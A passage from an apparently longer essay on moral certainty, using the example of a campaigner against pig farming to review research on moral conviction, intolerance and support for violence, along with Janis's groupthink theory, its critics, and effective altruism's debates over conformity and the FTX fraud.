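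Judith needs evidence of corruption other than the disagreement itself. The early opponent of slavery had such evidence in the slaveholders' profits. Judith would have it if, for example, the vet took a salary from a pork producers' association or had been caught giving false figures for how many sows live in crates.

Judith should also be careful about what she concludes from finding corruption in a critic. If he would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, his disagreement gives her no reason to doubt her belief, but it doesn't support the belief either. Likewise, a campaigner on her side who would call farming wrong whatever the facts were adds nothing to her case by agreeing with her.

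Judith needs separate evidence for her suspicion that one influence has corrupted everyone, because it protects her belief far more than any other suspicion does. Money can't be the common influence, since most people who eat meat earn nothing from it. Custom is more plausible, because nearly everyone she argues with grew up eating meat, and people tend to find what they grew up with acceptable, as they once did slavery. To test this, she could look for people who grew up without the custom, such as those from vegetarian families, and who have since thought hard about whether eating meat is wrong. If most of them agree with her, that supports both her view and her explanation of why others reject it. If many of them have decided that eating meat isn't wrong, she can't blame the custom for their answer.

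## How certainty leads to intolerance and support for force

Once Judith has concluded that money explains the farmer's opinion, she still has to decide how to treat him. She could sit well away from him at a parish meeting, refuse any deal that leaves him with pigs, reject a planning inquiry that finds in his favour, or burn down his barn. Psychologists have studied all these kinds of behaviour. They have good evidence that strong moral belief makes people keep away from opponents, but much weaker evidence that it makes them violent.

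Nearly all of this research measures moral conviction rather than naive realism. The studies seldom separate people who admit they might be mistaken from people who wouldn't, so they are only indirect evidence about naive realists.

### Keeping one's distance

*Interpersonal Consequences of Moral Judgments about Others* (Bauman and Helzer, 2023) describes a 2005 experiment by Skitka, Bauman and Sargis. They told student volunteers that they were about to meet another student, supposedly for a study of how people get acquainted. Each volunteer learned that the other student was strongly pro-choice. The experimenter then led the volunteer to a room where a bag and jacket lay on a chair, acted surprised that their owner was missing, and asked the volunteer to take another chair from a stack. When he came back, he measured the distance between the two chairs.

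The more moral conviction pro-life volunteers had about abortion, the more space they left between themselves and a pro-choice stranger, while pro-choice volunteers with more conviction left less. Conviction still predicted the distance after the researchers controlled for the strength of everyone's attitudes, which they had measured in class at the start of the semester. That control matters because people who care intensely about anything, such as a football club, may avoid those on the other side. Other researchers have since found the same effect with a pro-life stranger and with other issues.

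Surveys similarly show that people with stronger convictions on an issue are less comfortable having someone who disagrees as a friend or partner, and also as a shopkeeper or doctor. Skitka and colleagues report that this holds in China as well as the United States. One study found no link between conviction and prejudice, but it didn't account for whether participants agreed with the people they were judging. Since conviction draws people towards allies and away from opponents, the two effects could easily have cancelled out.

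Bauman and Helzer suggest an explanation that fits naive realism well. Psychologists call a situation "strong" when everyone knows what to do in it, as at a red light. We learn almost nothing about a driver who stops, but one who drives through seems reckless. If people think of moral questions as strong situations, they will blame a wrong answer on the other person's character. Judith would then avoid the farmer because she thinks only a callous man could miss something so plain.

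In *Moralized Health-Related Persuasion Undermines Social Cohesion*, Täuber (2018) surveyed 1,568 people across four studies, among them non-smokers, people of normal weight and employees with healthy habits. Those who saw health more as a moral matter thought worse of people who smoked, were overweight or lived unhealthily. Those who thought worse of these people showed less solidarity with them and were more willing to see them treated unequally. These are correlations, so some people may have disliked smokers first and found a moral reason later. But plenty of smokers agree that smoking is bad for them, so people can apparently become intolerant over a moral issue even when both sides accept the facts.

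### Refusing to compromise

People who see a political issue in moral terms think less of proposed compromises on it and of candidates who are willing to negotiate. Skitka and colleagues also describe experiments that adapted economic games to represent bargaining over political issues. Participants with moral convictions bargained more aggressively against someone they thought disagreed with them and were less likely to compromise.

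There can be a good reason to refuse a compromise. Someone who wants lower taxes gets part of what she wants from a small cut, whereas Judith thinks that a deal to close half the farms abandons the pigs on the other half. But if she refuses the deal, the pigs stay on all the farms, at least for now, and if she turns down larger pens because she finds no pen acceptable, they stay in the smaller ones.

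Conviction may also make people less interested in whether their actions work. Morgan studied a graduate assistants' strike, a campaign for a faculty union, and students' reactions to a compulsory test. In all three, people with stronger convictions were more inclined to take part. A feeling of obligation helped to explain why, but the belief that taking part would make a difference did not. This could help a movement survive years of failure, but it could also keep people loyal to a tactic that is not working.

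The same sense of obligation also leads people to do much good. During a refugee crisis in Hungary, people with stronger convictions were more likely to demonstrate for the refugees, collect donations and work in shelters. A meta-analysis covering 40 issues and 39,085 cases linked conviction to more voting and activism, equally on the left and the right.

### When a fair procedure gives the wrong answer

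People who disagree about right and wrong can still live together in peace if they accept the results of fair procedures. Someone who is sure she already knows the right answer has less reason to accept them, because she can judge a court by whether its verdict matches that answer.

In 2009, Bauman and Skitka studied a group decision about a donation to a charity whose aims either fitted or opposed participants' views on abortion. Only some participants had a say in the decision. Participants thought it fairer to have a say, but having one didn't make the choice of charity seem any fairer. For those who held their view of abortion with strong conviction, how fair the choice seemed depended only on which side the charity was on.

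In an earlier experiment by Skitka and Houston, participants learned that either the state had executed a criminal defendant after a fair trial or a vigilante had killed him before the trial began. Participants who were sure he was guilty thought his death equally fair in both cases, and those who were sure he was innocent thought it equally unfair. The trial made a difference only when his guilt was unclear. This is disturbing, but someone can think a murderer's death was fair and still want the vigilante who killed him to go to prison.

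Two other psychologists, Napier and Tyler, disputed the conclusion that conviction overrides concern for fair procedures. In *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns*, Skitka and Mullen (2008) defended their analysis but accepted that people's view of a procedure beforehand sometimes predicts their view of it afterwards, even when they have a moral stake in the result. So people with strong convictions may still care somewhat about fair procedures.

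### The Supreme Court and assisted dying

Psychologists were able to study this outside the laboratory when the George W. Bush administration tried to use a federal drug law to stop Oregon doctors from helping terminally ill patients to die. In January 2006, in *Gonzales v. Oregon*, the Supreme Court ruled for Oregon by six votes to three. The public was evenly divided at the time, according to Pew Research Center's *Supreme Court Upholds Oregon's Right to Die Law* (2006). The researchers had put their view on record before the ruling. Their grant summary, reproduced on the website Grantome, discusses the case as still undecided and cites evidence that people with a strong moral stake in a case care very little about due process.

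In *Gut Reactions*, Wisneski, Lytle and Skitka (2009) asked a nationally representative sample of 727 adults whether they trusted the US Supreme Court to make the right decision about assisted suicide. People with stronger moral convictions about the issue trusted the Court less, but the effect was small. After the researchers controlled for age, education, gender, income, religiosity and how strongly people supported or opposed assisted suicide, a person whose conviction was one standard deviation higher had only about a tenth of a standard deviation less trust. Going by the reported statistics, conviction explained roughly 1 per cent of the differences in trust that the other factors left unexplained. Many people with strong convictions must therefore have trusted the Court.

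The distrust didn't depend on which side people were on, and religiousness didn't explain it. More religious people trusted the Court more, by about the same small amount. People with strong convictions also answered the question about trust faster. The researchers take this as a sign of gut feeling, but these people might equally have settled the matter years earlier after a lot of thought.

*Gut Reactions* describes how, in 2006, groups in California that wanted to keep marriage between a man and a woman told their supporters not to trust the courts, even though an appeal court had just ruled in their favour. They feared the next court would rule against them, and wanted a constitutional amendment that would take the decision away from judges.

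Skitka, Bauman and Lytle studied how people reacted to the Court's ruling on assisted suicide. People's moral conviction about the issue, rather than how legitimate they had previously thought the Court, best predicted whether they thought the ruling fair and accepted it. Opponents with strong convictions thought it unfair and not binding, even if they had respected the Court before. Supporters with strong convictions thought it fair and binding, and their acceptance also seems to have had little to do with respect for the Court. Researchers found the same pattern after the Court struck down bans on same-sex marriage.

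These results don't describe the whole public, because many people don't see a moral issue at all. In a spring 2025 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 35 per cent of Americans thought it morally wrong for patients to end their lives with a doctor's help, 34 per cent thought it acceptable, and 29 per cent said it wasn't a moral issue.

Most of this evidence concerns what people say, but Mullen and Nadler tested how people behave. They showed people a legal decision that supported, opposed or had nothing to do with their convictions, then gave them a questionnaire and a pen and asked for both back. People were more likely to steal the pen after a decision that opposed their convictions than after one that supported them. Stealing a pen is far less serious than rioting, but the result suggests that a verdict people think immoral can weaken their respect for unrelated rules.

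We also want people to be independent of authority when the authority is wrong. Stanley Milgram found that many ordinary people would give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. He concluded that few people have the resources to resist authority even when it asks them to violate basic moral standards. Skitka and colleagues point out that nobody asked his participants whether they saw the situation in moral terms. If moral conviction makes people less deferential to authority, it may help a nurse refuse a cruel order as well as a campaigner ignore a fair verdict.

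### Approving of violence and committing it

Decety and colleagues list vigilantism and violence among the possible results of moral conviction. The studies closest to this claim measure quite different things, though most measure approval.

In a 2020 brain-imaging study, Workman, Yoder and Decety asked participants about their moral convictions on political issues, then scanned them while they judged how appropriate violent protests were. Some protests supposedly supported the participant's own views and others opposed them. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex varied with how much more appropriate participants found violence by their own side, and activity in the ventral striatum varied with moral conviction. Both regions help the brain register how much something is worth to us. The researchers concluded that conviction can make such violence seem more valuable and override people's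 natural aversion to harm.

That goes further than a brain scan can show. Decety and colleagues report in their own review that the same regions respond to food and money, and that they became active when devout Mormons felt the Holy Spirit. Activity there could mean that a person approves of a riot, or only that they are pleased their side is winning. None of the participants had to do anything violent.

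Mooijman and colleagues (2018) came nearer to studying actual violence by looking at the 2015 Baltimore protests that followed the death of Freddie Gray, a young black man who was fatally injured in police custody. They found that people used more moral language on Twitter on days when the protests turned violent, and that the number of moral tweets in an hour predicted how many arrests followed. But the people tweeting may not have been the people arrested. Arrests also depend on police decisions, and tension on the day could have caused both the tweets and the arrests. In experiments, the same researchers found that people who saw an issue as moral were more likely to endorse violent protest over it, depending on how far they believed that others shared their values. These experiments are better evidence about causes, but they again measured only approval of violence.

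In Mexico City, "lynching" usually means that a crowd beats a suspected thief, who usually survives. For *How Moral Beliefs Influence Collective Violence. Evidence From Lynching in Mexico* (Nussio, 2023), interviewers described such a case to 2,183 residents without using the word "lynching". In the case, a man robs a woman at knifepoint, a passer-by overpowers him, and a crowd gathers, insults him and "punishes" him. About 71 per cent agreed with the crowd, 45.2 per cent said they would take part in something similar, and 9.6 per cent said they had done so.

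Nearly five times as many people said they would join in a lynching as had ever done so. Some of those who hadn't probably never had the chance, since only about 23 per cent had seen one. But willingness and past participation were only weakly correlated (0.25), so attitude surveys are poor predictors of who will use violence.

Some psychologists think that people have to switch off their moral standards before they can hurt anyone, while others think that people often hurt someone because their moral standards seem to require it. Nussio found support for both ideas. He had interviewers ask everyone 38 questions about moral matters, either before or after the story about the thief. People who heard the moral questions first were less willing to take part (2.15 against 2.42 on a scale of 1 to 4) and more likely to mention compassion or something like it as their main feeling about the thief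 (20.6 per cent against 13.7). Thinking about morality seems to have restrained them. But one of the questions was whether it is ever right to kill, and Nussio couldn't separate the effect of that reminder from the effect of thinking about morality in general.

Nussio also measured how much more weight people gave to the group values of loyalty, authority and purity than to fairness and avoiding harm. Each extra point on that measure, which ran from −2.9 to 1.9, went with an extra 0.27 points of willingness to join in a lynching. People who gave more weight to group values were also more likely to have taken part in the past, though this link was no longer statistically reliable when he compared people within the same neighbourhood and added more controls. Many participants in lynchings say they act for justice. Nussio believes them, but thinks people who stay away also care about justice,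 so that concern doesn't distinguish the two groups.

Nussio didn't measure moral conviction, so his results can't show whether more certain people are more violent. But they make it doubtful that conviction affects everyone the same way. Someone convinced that nobody may hurt a captive and someone convinced that the neighbourhood must defend itself might both score 5 out of 5 on Skitka's questions but behave in opposite ways.

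Violence is also so rare that, even if strong conviction makes it more likely, we could infer little about any particular campaigner. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 in a million people with strong convictions attack someone over a cause, compared with 5 in a million people without them. People with strong convictions would then be four times as likely to attack someone, but 999,980 in every million of them would never do so.

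### Does it take moral realism?

After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, people in the effective altruism movement argued about whether moral certainty had made the exchange's founder dangerous. One of them claimed that certainty is a problem only in moral realists. A realist who is sure she knows the true standard of what is good may think she is helping people by overriding their wishes, because they'll be better off by that standard even if they disagree. An anti-realist can be just as sure of what she values, but she has no reason to think that everyone else ought to value it, and can treat moral disagreement like a difference of political interests.

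The claim identifies a real temptation, but a critic in the same debate pointed out that the opposite story is easy to tell. An anti-realist who cares more about preventing suffering than about tolerance may see nothing to stop her from acting on that preference, while a realist may feel bound not to force even good aims on others because she believes that doing so is objectively wrong. In both cases, the person's behaviour depends on what she thinks she may do to people who disagree.

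Support for force doesn't always go with moral certainty. In 1921, a year before he took power, Benito Mussolini praised relativism, arguing that if all ideologies are equally fictions, anyone may invent his own and try to impose it with all his energy. The early Quakers were as certain as anyone that they had access to moral truth, yet in the 1660s they assured Charles II that they wouldn't fight with weapons for any cause.

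The psychological evidence doesn't settle the question either. People with stronger convictions tend to regard them as more objective and to be less tolerant of those who disagree. But these tendencies may occur in different people, so it doesn't follow that regarding a belief as objective makes people intolerant. Naive realism seems more dangerous than moral realism, because a naive realist thinks that only ignorant or bad people could disagree with her. Still, a naive realist who is just as certain that force is wrong may never use it.

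### Knowing better

People who override others often rely on an argument that sounds like common sense. Judith might say, "I know that farming pigs is wrong. The farmer objects to my stopping him only because he believes it isn't wrong. He is mistaken, so I can ignore his objection."

Even if she does know the moral truth, it doesn't follow that she can ignore everything the farmer says, because he may be wrong about ethics but right about other things. If he shouts that the sows will run onto the motorway when she opens the gate, she ought to listen.

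The bigger mistake is to treat an objection only as evidence. It can also be a refusal, and a refusal can count even when it rests on a false belief. Suppose a patient will die without a blood transfusion but refuses it for religious reasons. The doctor may be sure that the patient's religion is false, and may even be right. In many countries, she still may not give the transfusion if the patient is an adult who understands the consequences. The law forbids it because the decision belongs to the patient, not because doctors might be wrong about the need for blood.

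Philosophers have debated a more careful version of the argument. Joseph Raz held that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons he already has by following her directions than by relying on his own judgment. That explains why it makes sense to obey an air traffic controller. In *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, Kenneth Himma considers several readings of Raz's principle and argues that none succeeds. A good financial adviser would probably manage my savings better than I do, so I may be foolish to ignore her, but that doesn't entitle her to move my money without asking. Raz has a partial answer, because he also held that in some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. But if that is true, knowing better isn't enough to give someone authority.

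### From "this is wrong" to "I may stop you"

Judith could fairly reply that the farmer, unlike the patient, is hurting the pigs and not himself. If a man keeps a prisoner in his cellar, nobody thinks his refusal to open the door should count for much. This is a good reply, and it explains why appeals to tolerance don't persuade reformers. But it isn't enough to justify force, because "I may use force to stop it" is a different claim from "this is wrong" and needs more support.

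Many acts are wrong even though nobody may use force to stop them. A son who promised to visit his mother in hospital is wrong to break his promise, but nobody may drag him there. Even with serious wrongs, it matters who uses force, how much they use, and whether something milder would work. A shopkeeper may hold a thief until the police come, but he may not jail the thief himself. Force must also have a reasonable chance of working and must not do more harm than it prevents.

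Some invented figures show how little Judith's certainty helps with all this. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.95 that farming pigs is wrong, 0.3 that burning an empty barn would reduce farming and not just win sympathy for farmers, and 0.9 that nobody would get hurt. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.26. Complete certainty that farming is wrong would raise it only to 0.27. Her main doubt is whether the fire would work, and she can't learn that from having seen a man kill piglets. If Morgan's results apply to her, she may also be too concerned with her duty to ask whether it would.

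Judith also has to consider what would happen if other people followed the same rule. In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), Locke argued against letting rulers enforce the true religion. Every church is orthodox to itself, he said, so in practice each ruler would enforce whatever religion he believed. If Judith may burn barns because she knows that farming is wrong, then Owen, who is just as sure that abortion is wrong, will conclude that he may burn down the clinic. She can answer that the rule permits force only to people who are right, and that Owen is wrong. But each of them can apply that rule only by consulting their own beliefs.

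This is a strong reason to leave most force to laws and courts that people on both sides can challenge, but not a reason to rule out force altogether. Someone who hears a neighbour beating a child may break down the door without waiting for a court, even though she could be mistaken, as long as she has good evidence that the child is in danger and no quicker or gentler way to help. Laws can also be unjust, as they were under slavery. Hardly anyone now doubts that John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms in the 1850s, was right about slavery, but people still disagree about whether he was right to kill in fighting it.

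## Groupthink: when a group takes its own goodness for granted

Judith would probably talk to other people in the campaign before deciding about the barn, and if they all thought burning it was a good idea, she would feel surer. Whether she should depends on how they came to agree. In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis argued that members of a close group can want agreement so much that they stop judging their options realistically. He chose the name in the early 1970s to sound like a word from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

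Janis started from a question President John F. Kennedy asked about himself and his advisers: "How could we have been so stupid?" In April 1961 the CIA had landed a force of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose army defeated them within days. Janis didn't think stupidity could explain the decision, because the advisers were some of the most capable people in American government. He studied how they and other groups had reached disastrous decisions, and compared these groups with others that had decided well.

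### Conditions, symptoms and defects

In *Beyond Fiasco*, Aldag and Fuller (1993) set out Janis's model as a chain of causes. It begins with cohesion, which roughly means that members like one another and value belonging to the group. Janis thought cohesion was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. A group is more at risk if it is cut off from outside experts, its leader pushes a favourite plan, it has no settled method for comparing options, or its members share a background and ideology. Stress adds to the risk, especially when nobody expects to find a better plan than the leader's. So does low self-esteem, which may follow a recent failure or the feeling that every option is morally wrong.

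These conditions make members seek agreement, and Janis listed eight symptoms of this. The examples here are his, and all but the second come from the Bay of Pigs.

| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | The advisers thought they could keep America's role secret, even after news of the plan leaked |
| Shared rationalisations | Some of President Johnson's advisers expected six weeks of bombing to bring North Vietnam to peace talks, and said that another four would do it if six didn't |
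| Belief in the group's inherent morality | Senator William Fulbright told the group his misgivings, and Kennedy moved on without asking for reactions |
| Stereotypes of opponents | The advisers thought that Castro's forces were feeble and that he wasn't clever enough to put down an uprising |
| Pressure on dissenters | Kennedy let the CIA rebut each doubt at once, and called for votes without asking the one man he knew had serious objections |
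| Self-censorship | That man, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, had objected in a memorandum but raised only "a few timid questions" in meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Members took silence for agreement, although Kennedy and his two most senior cabinet secretaries had very different ideas of the plan |
| Mindguards, who keep unwelcome information from the group | Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, didn't pass on the objections of three officials outside the group |

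As a result, the group considers too few options and goals, gathers too little information, and attends mostly to whatever supports the plan it already prefers. It doesn't reconsider the risks of that plan or the merits of the options it rejected, and it has no plan for what to do if things go wrong.

Janis attributed groupthink more to members' wish for unity than to fear of speaking. He thought that the more accepted members feel, the less they fear punishment for disagreeing. But they also become more anxious to avoid disunity, so they go easy on one another's ideas, even in their own thoughts.

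### Good people, so a good plan

The third symptom is the closest to naive realism. Janis wrote that victims of groupthink "believe unquestionably in the inherent morality of their in-group", and so tend to ignore the moral consequences of their decisions. Judith looked at what the man did to the piglets and thinks she saw that it was wrong, whereas a member of one of Janis's groups may never consider the moral question, because he is sure that people like his colleagues wouldn't do anything wicked. Someone could easily hold both beliefs. If Judith thinks her colleagues are the people who can see what farming really is, she may also trust them to see whether arson is acceptable.

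Several of the other symptoms protect this belief. If the group sees its enemies as evil, negotiating with them seems pointless and harsh treatment seems deserved. A member with a moral objection may keep it to himself because raising it would seem like accusing his friends of wrongdoing. The others then take his silence for agreement and conclude that nobody decent sees a problem.

Schlesinger's case shows what happens to someone who does object. At a birthday party, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, asked him why he opposed the invasion. After listening, Kennedy told him that he might be right or wrong, but the president had made up his mind and everyone should now help the president. Kennedy treated the objection as a question of loyalty instead of saying it was mistaken, and a person can't answer that kind of complaint with better arguments.

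Janis's evidence for this symptom is thin, as he partly admits. It is usually what people didn't say in meetings, and people can fail to mention morality for many reasons. The National Security Archive (2026), a Washington organisation that publishes declassified records, describes how the CIA recruited mobsters to poison Castro before the invasion. Silence about morality could mean that the officials involved believed their side's goodness permitted even this, or that they thought morality had nothing to do with secret operations.

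Janis also finds the symptom in cases where people raised a moral concern. When Johnson's advisers chose bombing targets in North Vietnam, they weighed four factors, including the danger of heavy civilian casualties. Janis suspects that having this danger on their checklist made them feel morally justified. He may be right, but if ignoring civilian deaths and considering them both count as evidence of the symptom, it's hard to see how officials planning a war could show that they didn't have it.

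### What the archives changed

Janis relied heavily on what participants such as Schlesinger had written about the meetings. He knew that the CIA's intelligence had been faulty, but he blamed the advisers for not questioning it. Records released later indicate that more of the blame lay outside the meetings than he had thought.

The most important is a report by the CIA's own inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, which remained secret until the late 1990s. The head of the CIA had most of the 20 copies burned. According to the National Security Archive, Kirkpatrick spent almost six months on the report and found that the plan depended on the invasion setting off an uprising against Castro, though the agency had no evidence that many Cubans could or would join one. He also concluded that CIA officials had misled the White House into thinking success was still likely, when they should have told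 the president to call the operation off.

Others involved disputed this. The office of Richard Bissell, who ran the operation, wrote a rebuttal. Jack Hawkins, its paramilitary chief, put much of the blame on Kennedy's decision to cancel air strikes on the day of the landing. *Confessions of Allen Dulles* describes drafts in which Dulles, then the CIA's director, answered the charge that his agency had misled the president.

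The historian Piero Gleijeses (1995) drew on declassified documents and interviews for *Ships in the Night*, in which he blamed a misunderstanding between the CIA and the White House. Each wrongly assumed that they were "speaking the same language". This resembles Janis's illusion of unanimity, but it arose between two organisations, so a wish to preserve a friendly atmosphere among a few advisers can't fully explain it. Newer evidence also suggests that Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences. A president worried about looking weak may approve a bad plan regardless of how well his advisers get along.

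Another reanalysis suggests that some of the agreement was insincere. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that in 1989 the psychologist Clark McCauley sorted Janis's cases by whether members had come to believe in the plan or had merely gone along with it. McCauley put the Bay of Pigs among the cases of going along. Schlesinger certainly fits, since he kept quiet under the group's pressure but never stopped thinking that the invasion was a mistake.

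### Whether cohesion does the harm

In 1992, Philip Tetlock and four colleagues carried out the most thorough test of Janis's historical work, examining ten decisions. For each one, they used a standard set of statements about group behavior to record how historical accounts described the group. They compared the resulting profile with an ideal case of groupthink and with ideal cases of careful decision-making. The results matched Janis's classifications for all seven of his original cases. The British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany also looked like groupthink.

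The method can distinguish a bad outcome from a bad process. President Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran failed badly but didn't match the groupthink profile, as it would have if historians described any group whose plan failed as closed-minded. The method still depends on the accuracy of the histories, and some of the historians may have read Janis, which could have influenced their accounts.

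Tetlock and his colleagues also estimated how strongly each part of the model led to the next. Faults in the group's structure and procedures were strongly linked to seeking agreement, which was strongly linked to the symptoms, which were strongly linked to defective decisions. Cohesion and a stressful situation were each only weakly linked to seeking agreement. Similarly, all the groups McCauley studied were cohesive, including those that decided well, so cohesion couldn't have distinguished the bad decisions from the good ones.

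Experiments have also given little support to Janis's claim about cohesion. Researchers have formed groups of friends and groups of strangers, or told students that their personalities were compatible, and then given the groups a problem to solve. Some of these studies found that cohesion made no difference. In one, members of the less cohesive groups censored themselves more, the opposite of what Janis predicted. Esser also describes a meta-analysis of nine studies that found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, though cohesion based on mutual liking may do harm in large groups.

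*Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, by Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, provides the best experimental case for blaming cohesion. The researchers made some groups more cohesive by giving them labels and having members discuss what they had in common. They threatened some groups' self-esteem by warning that a video of their discussion would be shown in training classes if they did badly. Groups that were both cohesive and threatened made poor decisions, but so did groups that were neither. In a later experiment, threatened groups made better decisions if they had an excuse for performing poorly. Perhaps members of a close group defend a bad plan because admitting its flaws would make the group look bad. If so, a reform movement may make its worst decisions when newspapers are attacking its character.

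These tests have given more support to the role of leadership. Groups whose leaders pressed for their own solution generally discussed fewer facts and options, and in one study their members reported more self-censorship. Poor procedures also seem to do some harm. In one experiment, groups that had to decide unanimously made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority.

Reviewers disagree about what the evidence shows. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years. They concluded that the studies had rarely found all the effects together, that few experiments had produced the bad decisions supposed to characterize groupthink, and that nobody had confirmed the full chain of causes. They thought it ironic that people had so uncritically accepted a theory about uncritical agreement.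 Esser thought it was too early to judge the theory.

Turner and Pratkanis count a 1984 study by Callaway and Esser as showing no harm to decisions, but Esser reports that there was harm once he and Callaway regrouped the results by how cohesive members said their groups were. Regrouping data after a first analysis finds nothing is a good way to get ideas for another experiment, but the new results are weak evidence.

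Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, is much harsher on Janis's model. He describes a 2000 experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of the model's predictions. Two came out as Janis would have expected, and seven produced statistically significant results in the opposite direction. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23 at the usual threshold, so the seven reversals are a real problem for the model. Aldag also complains that people now call any bad group decision groupthink, which makes the term useless as an explanation.

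I think there is good evidence that cohesion alone doesn't cause the harm, and that domineering leaders and poor procedures narrow a group's discussion. They may also make its decisions worse, but that is less certain. The experiments can't show that intense loyalty is harmless, because they tested students who had met an hour earlier rather than people who had given up careers for a cause.

There is less evidence about belief in the group's own morality. Janis considered the Watergate cover-up his best example of groupthink, yet he found every symptom among President Nixon's aides except a belief in their own morality. In a 1986 study by Moorhead and Montanari, however, groups whose leaders promoted a preferred solution were more likely to discourage dissent and to show an illusion of morality. Members' answers about their group's morality also correlated with their answers about whether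 it was unanimous.

### How agreement can feed on itself

That last finding fits a process that could make a movement steadily surer of itself. People treat a moral belief as more objective when they think others share it. Janis similarly says that when people who respect one another reach a unanimous view, each is likely to feel that it must be true. Once the belief feels like a fact, something seems wrong with any member who doubts it. The others stop listening to him, and he leaves or keeps quiet. The group then looks more unanimous, which makes the belief feel even more like a fact.

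Suppose Judith's campaign has 20 members, and 14 of them (70 per cent) think it would be wrong to negotiate with farmers for larger pens. If three of the six doubters leave, agreement rises to 82 per cent (14 of 17). If two of the remaining three then stop speaking up, agreement among those who still give an opinion rises to 93 per cent (14 of 15). A newcomer would find the campaign almost unanimous, although nobody has changed their mind or learned anything about pigs. If doubters always leave or keep quiet, the campaign will end up looking unanimous whether or not the majority is right.

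This can happen without the group expelling anyone. Janis cites the historian James Thomson, who worked in Johnson's White House, on how the president's advisers "domesticated" doubters. They welcomed a doubter as long as he didn't take his doubts outside or question the group's basic assumptions. Johnson greeted one doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Having Moyers there may have helped the others believe they had heard the case against bombing.

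There is evidence for parts of this loop, but none of the studies described here followed a group through all of it. The evidence for the first step comes from experiments on perceived consensus, for the second from research into how people explain disagreement, and for the third mostly from case histories. The loop can also fail to start, because nobody can mistake a group for unanimous when several members argue openly, and people with strong convictions of their own tend to resist a majority. Cults have much less open argument to stop the loop, because their leaders control who may speak and to whom.

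### Effective altruism and "value-alignment"

Effective altruists have argued about these dangers in public. Their reform movement tries to work out, with evidence and careful reasoning, how its members can do the most good with their money and careers. In 2020 Carla Zoe Cremer, who had spent about five years around the movement, posted a long criticism on its main online forum. She objected to its preference for "value-aligned" people.

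Cremer granted that it's efficient to work with people who agree with you, since a team that keeps debating the scientific method won't get much done. But leading organisations used "value-aligned" to decide whom to hire and fund without clearly defining it. In practice, she thought, it meant sharing most of the movement's assumptions, methods and priorities, and often its reading and diet too. She worried that people who agreed so much would share the same blind spots, so the movement might make mistakes that nobody inside it could notice. She thought this was too great a risk for a group hoping to act for all of humanity.

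Cremer's best evidence was about ethics. In a 2019 survey, 81 per cent of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Among professional philosophers the figure was 23 per cent. Cremer acknowledged that effective altruists might simply be right. They might also have held this view before they joined, since a movement devoted to getting the best results will attract people who think results are what matter. The survey therefore doesn't show that the group caused its members to agree.

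Cremer also described how the movement's respect for intelligence could discourage criticism. If you don't understand an admired leader's choice, either the leader is wrong or you have missed something, and admitting this in public risks showing that you are slow. She thought members welcomed criticism of details, which made them feel open-minded, but were likely to see someone who questioned the foundations as an outsider who "doesn't get it". Some members told her they shared her worries but had kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding. This wasn't groupthink in Janis's main sense, because these members knew they disagreed.

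Many who replied agreed with much of this. One member accepted that people in the movement deferred too readily to leaders and gave too much weight to amateur research by their peers, but thought she had exaggerated the movement's role. This member saw effective altruists who work on the long-term future as more like an interest group than a government. They speak up for future people but won't decide what happens to them, so the member thought it was acceptable for these effective altruists to be alike.

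They disagreed about academic journals. The same member argued that reviewers often don't care about the questions effective altruists ask, while another thought publishing was not that hard and would bring in outside readers and reviewers. Someone else thought uniformity was useful at the start, when a movement needs a clear identity, but that the time had come to loosen it. Readers also complained about her evidence. She had quoted admiring questions to a well-known philosopher as signs of hero worship, and one reader thought they were just the nice things people say to a guest.

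This doesn't look like a group that silences its critics. But Cremer had said that members welcome criticism as long as it stays shallow, so she could explain a friendly reception as easily as a hostile one. A better test would be whether organisations later hired or funded people who rejected the movement's basic assumptions. Cremer didn't claim to have measured any of this. She said she was describing tendencies she had seen, didn't know how common they were, and wanted someone to collect better data.

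### Bad doctrine or one man's crime

Two years later the movement faced a much worse problem when the exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's most famous donor and had gone into finance partly to give money away. He had misused customers' deposits on a huge scale and is now serving a 25-year prison sentence.

In *The Problem with Effective Altruism*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk describes two interpretations of the fraud. Opponents of the movement think it exposed something rotten in the doctrine. They argue that someone who believes that only results matter, and that his fortune will save thousands of lives, can easily conclude that rules about other people's deposits don't apply to him. Defenders reply that a good idea happened to have a crook among its supporters. Mounk takes a position between the two and thinks the case exposes some of the movement's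 real weaknesses.

He suggests two explanations that don't fit together very well. One is that great wealth changes people, so a young idealist who sets out to earn money for charity may come to want it for himself. The other is that effective altruists, like Marxists, believe they have found the true way to improve the world and have a leading part in doing so, which gives them an excuse to break ordinary moral rules. The doctrine is much more to blame if the second is right, because Bankman-Fried would then have acted on his ideals rather than lost them.

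Mounk supports the second reading by imagining what Bankman-Fried told himself when FTX ran into trouble. The monologue is believable, but it isn't evidence of what he thought. Plenty of people have committed financial fraud without any moral theory, and most effective altruists have given money away without stealing it. But a doctrine can make a crime easier to excuse even if very few believers commit one. To choose between the readings, we would need to know what he believed when he took the money, and his later account would be unreliable because he had so much to gain from it.

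Even if the doctrine had nothing to do with the fraud, one can ask why people in the movement didn't see it coming. Mounk notes that many of the movement's intellectual leaders were Bankman-Fried's close friends, and that most of its core institutions relied on his money. Groupthink might explain why they trusted him, since someone so committed to doing good would have seemed an unlikely thief. But professional investors trusted him too, and they weren't relying on his ethics. A charity that depends on one donor also has a reason not to ask where his money comes from, whatever its staff think of their own goodness.

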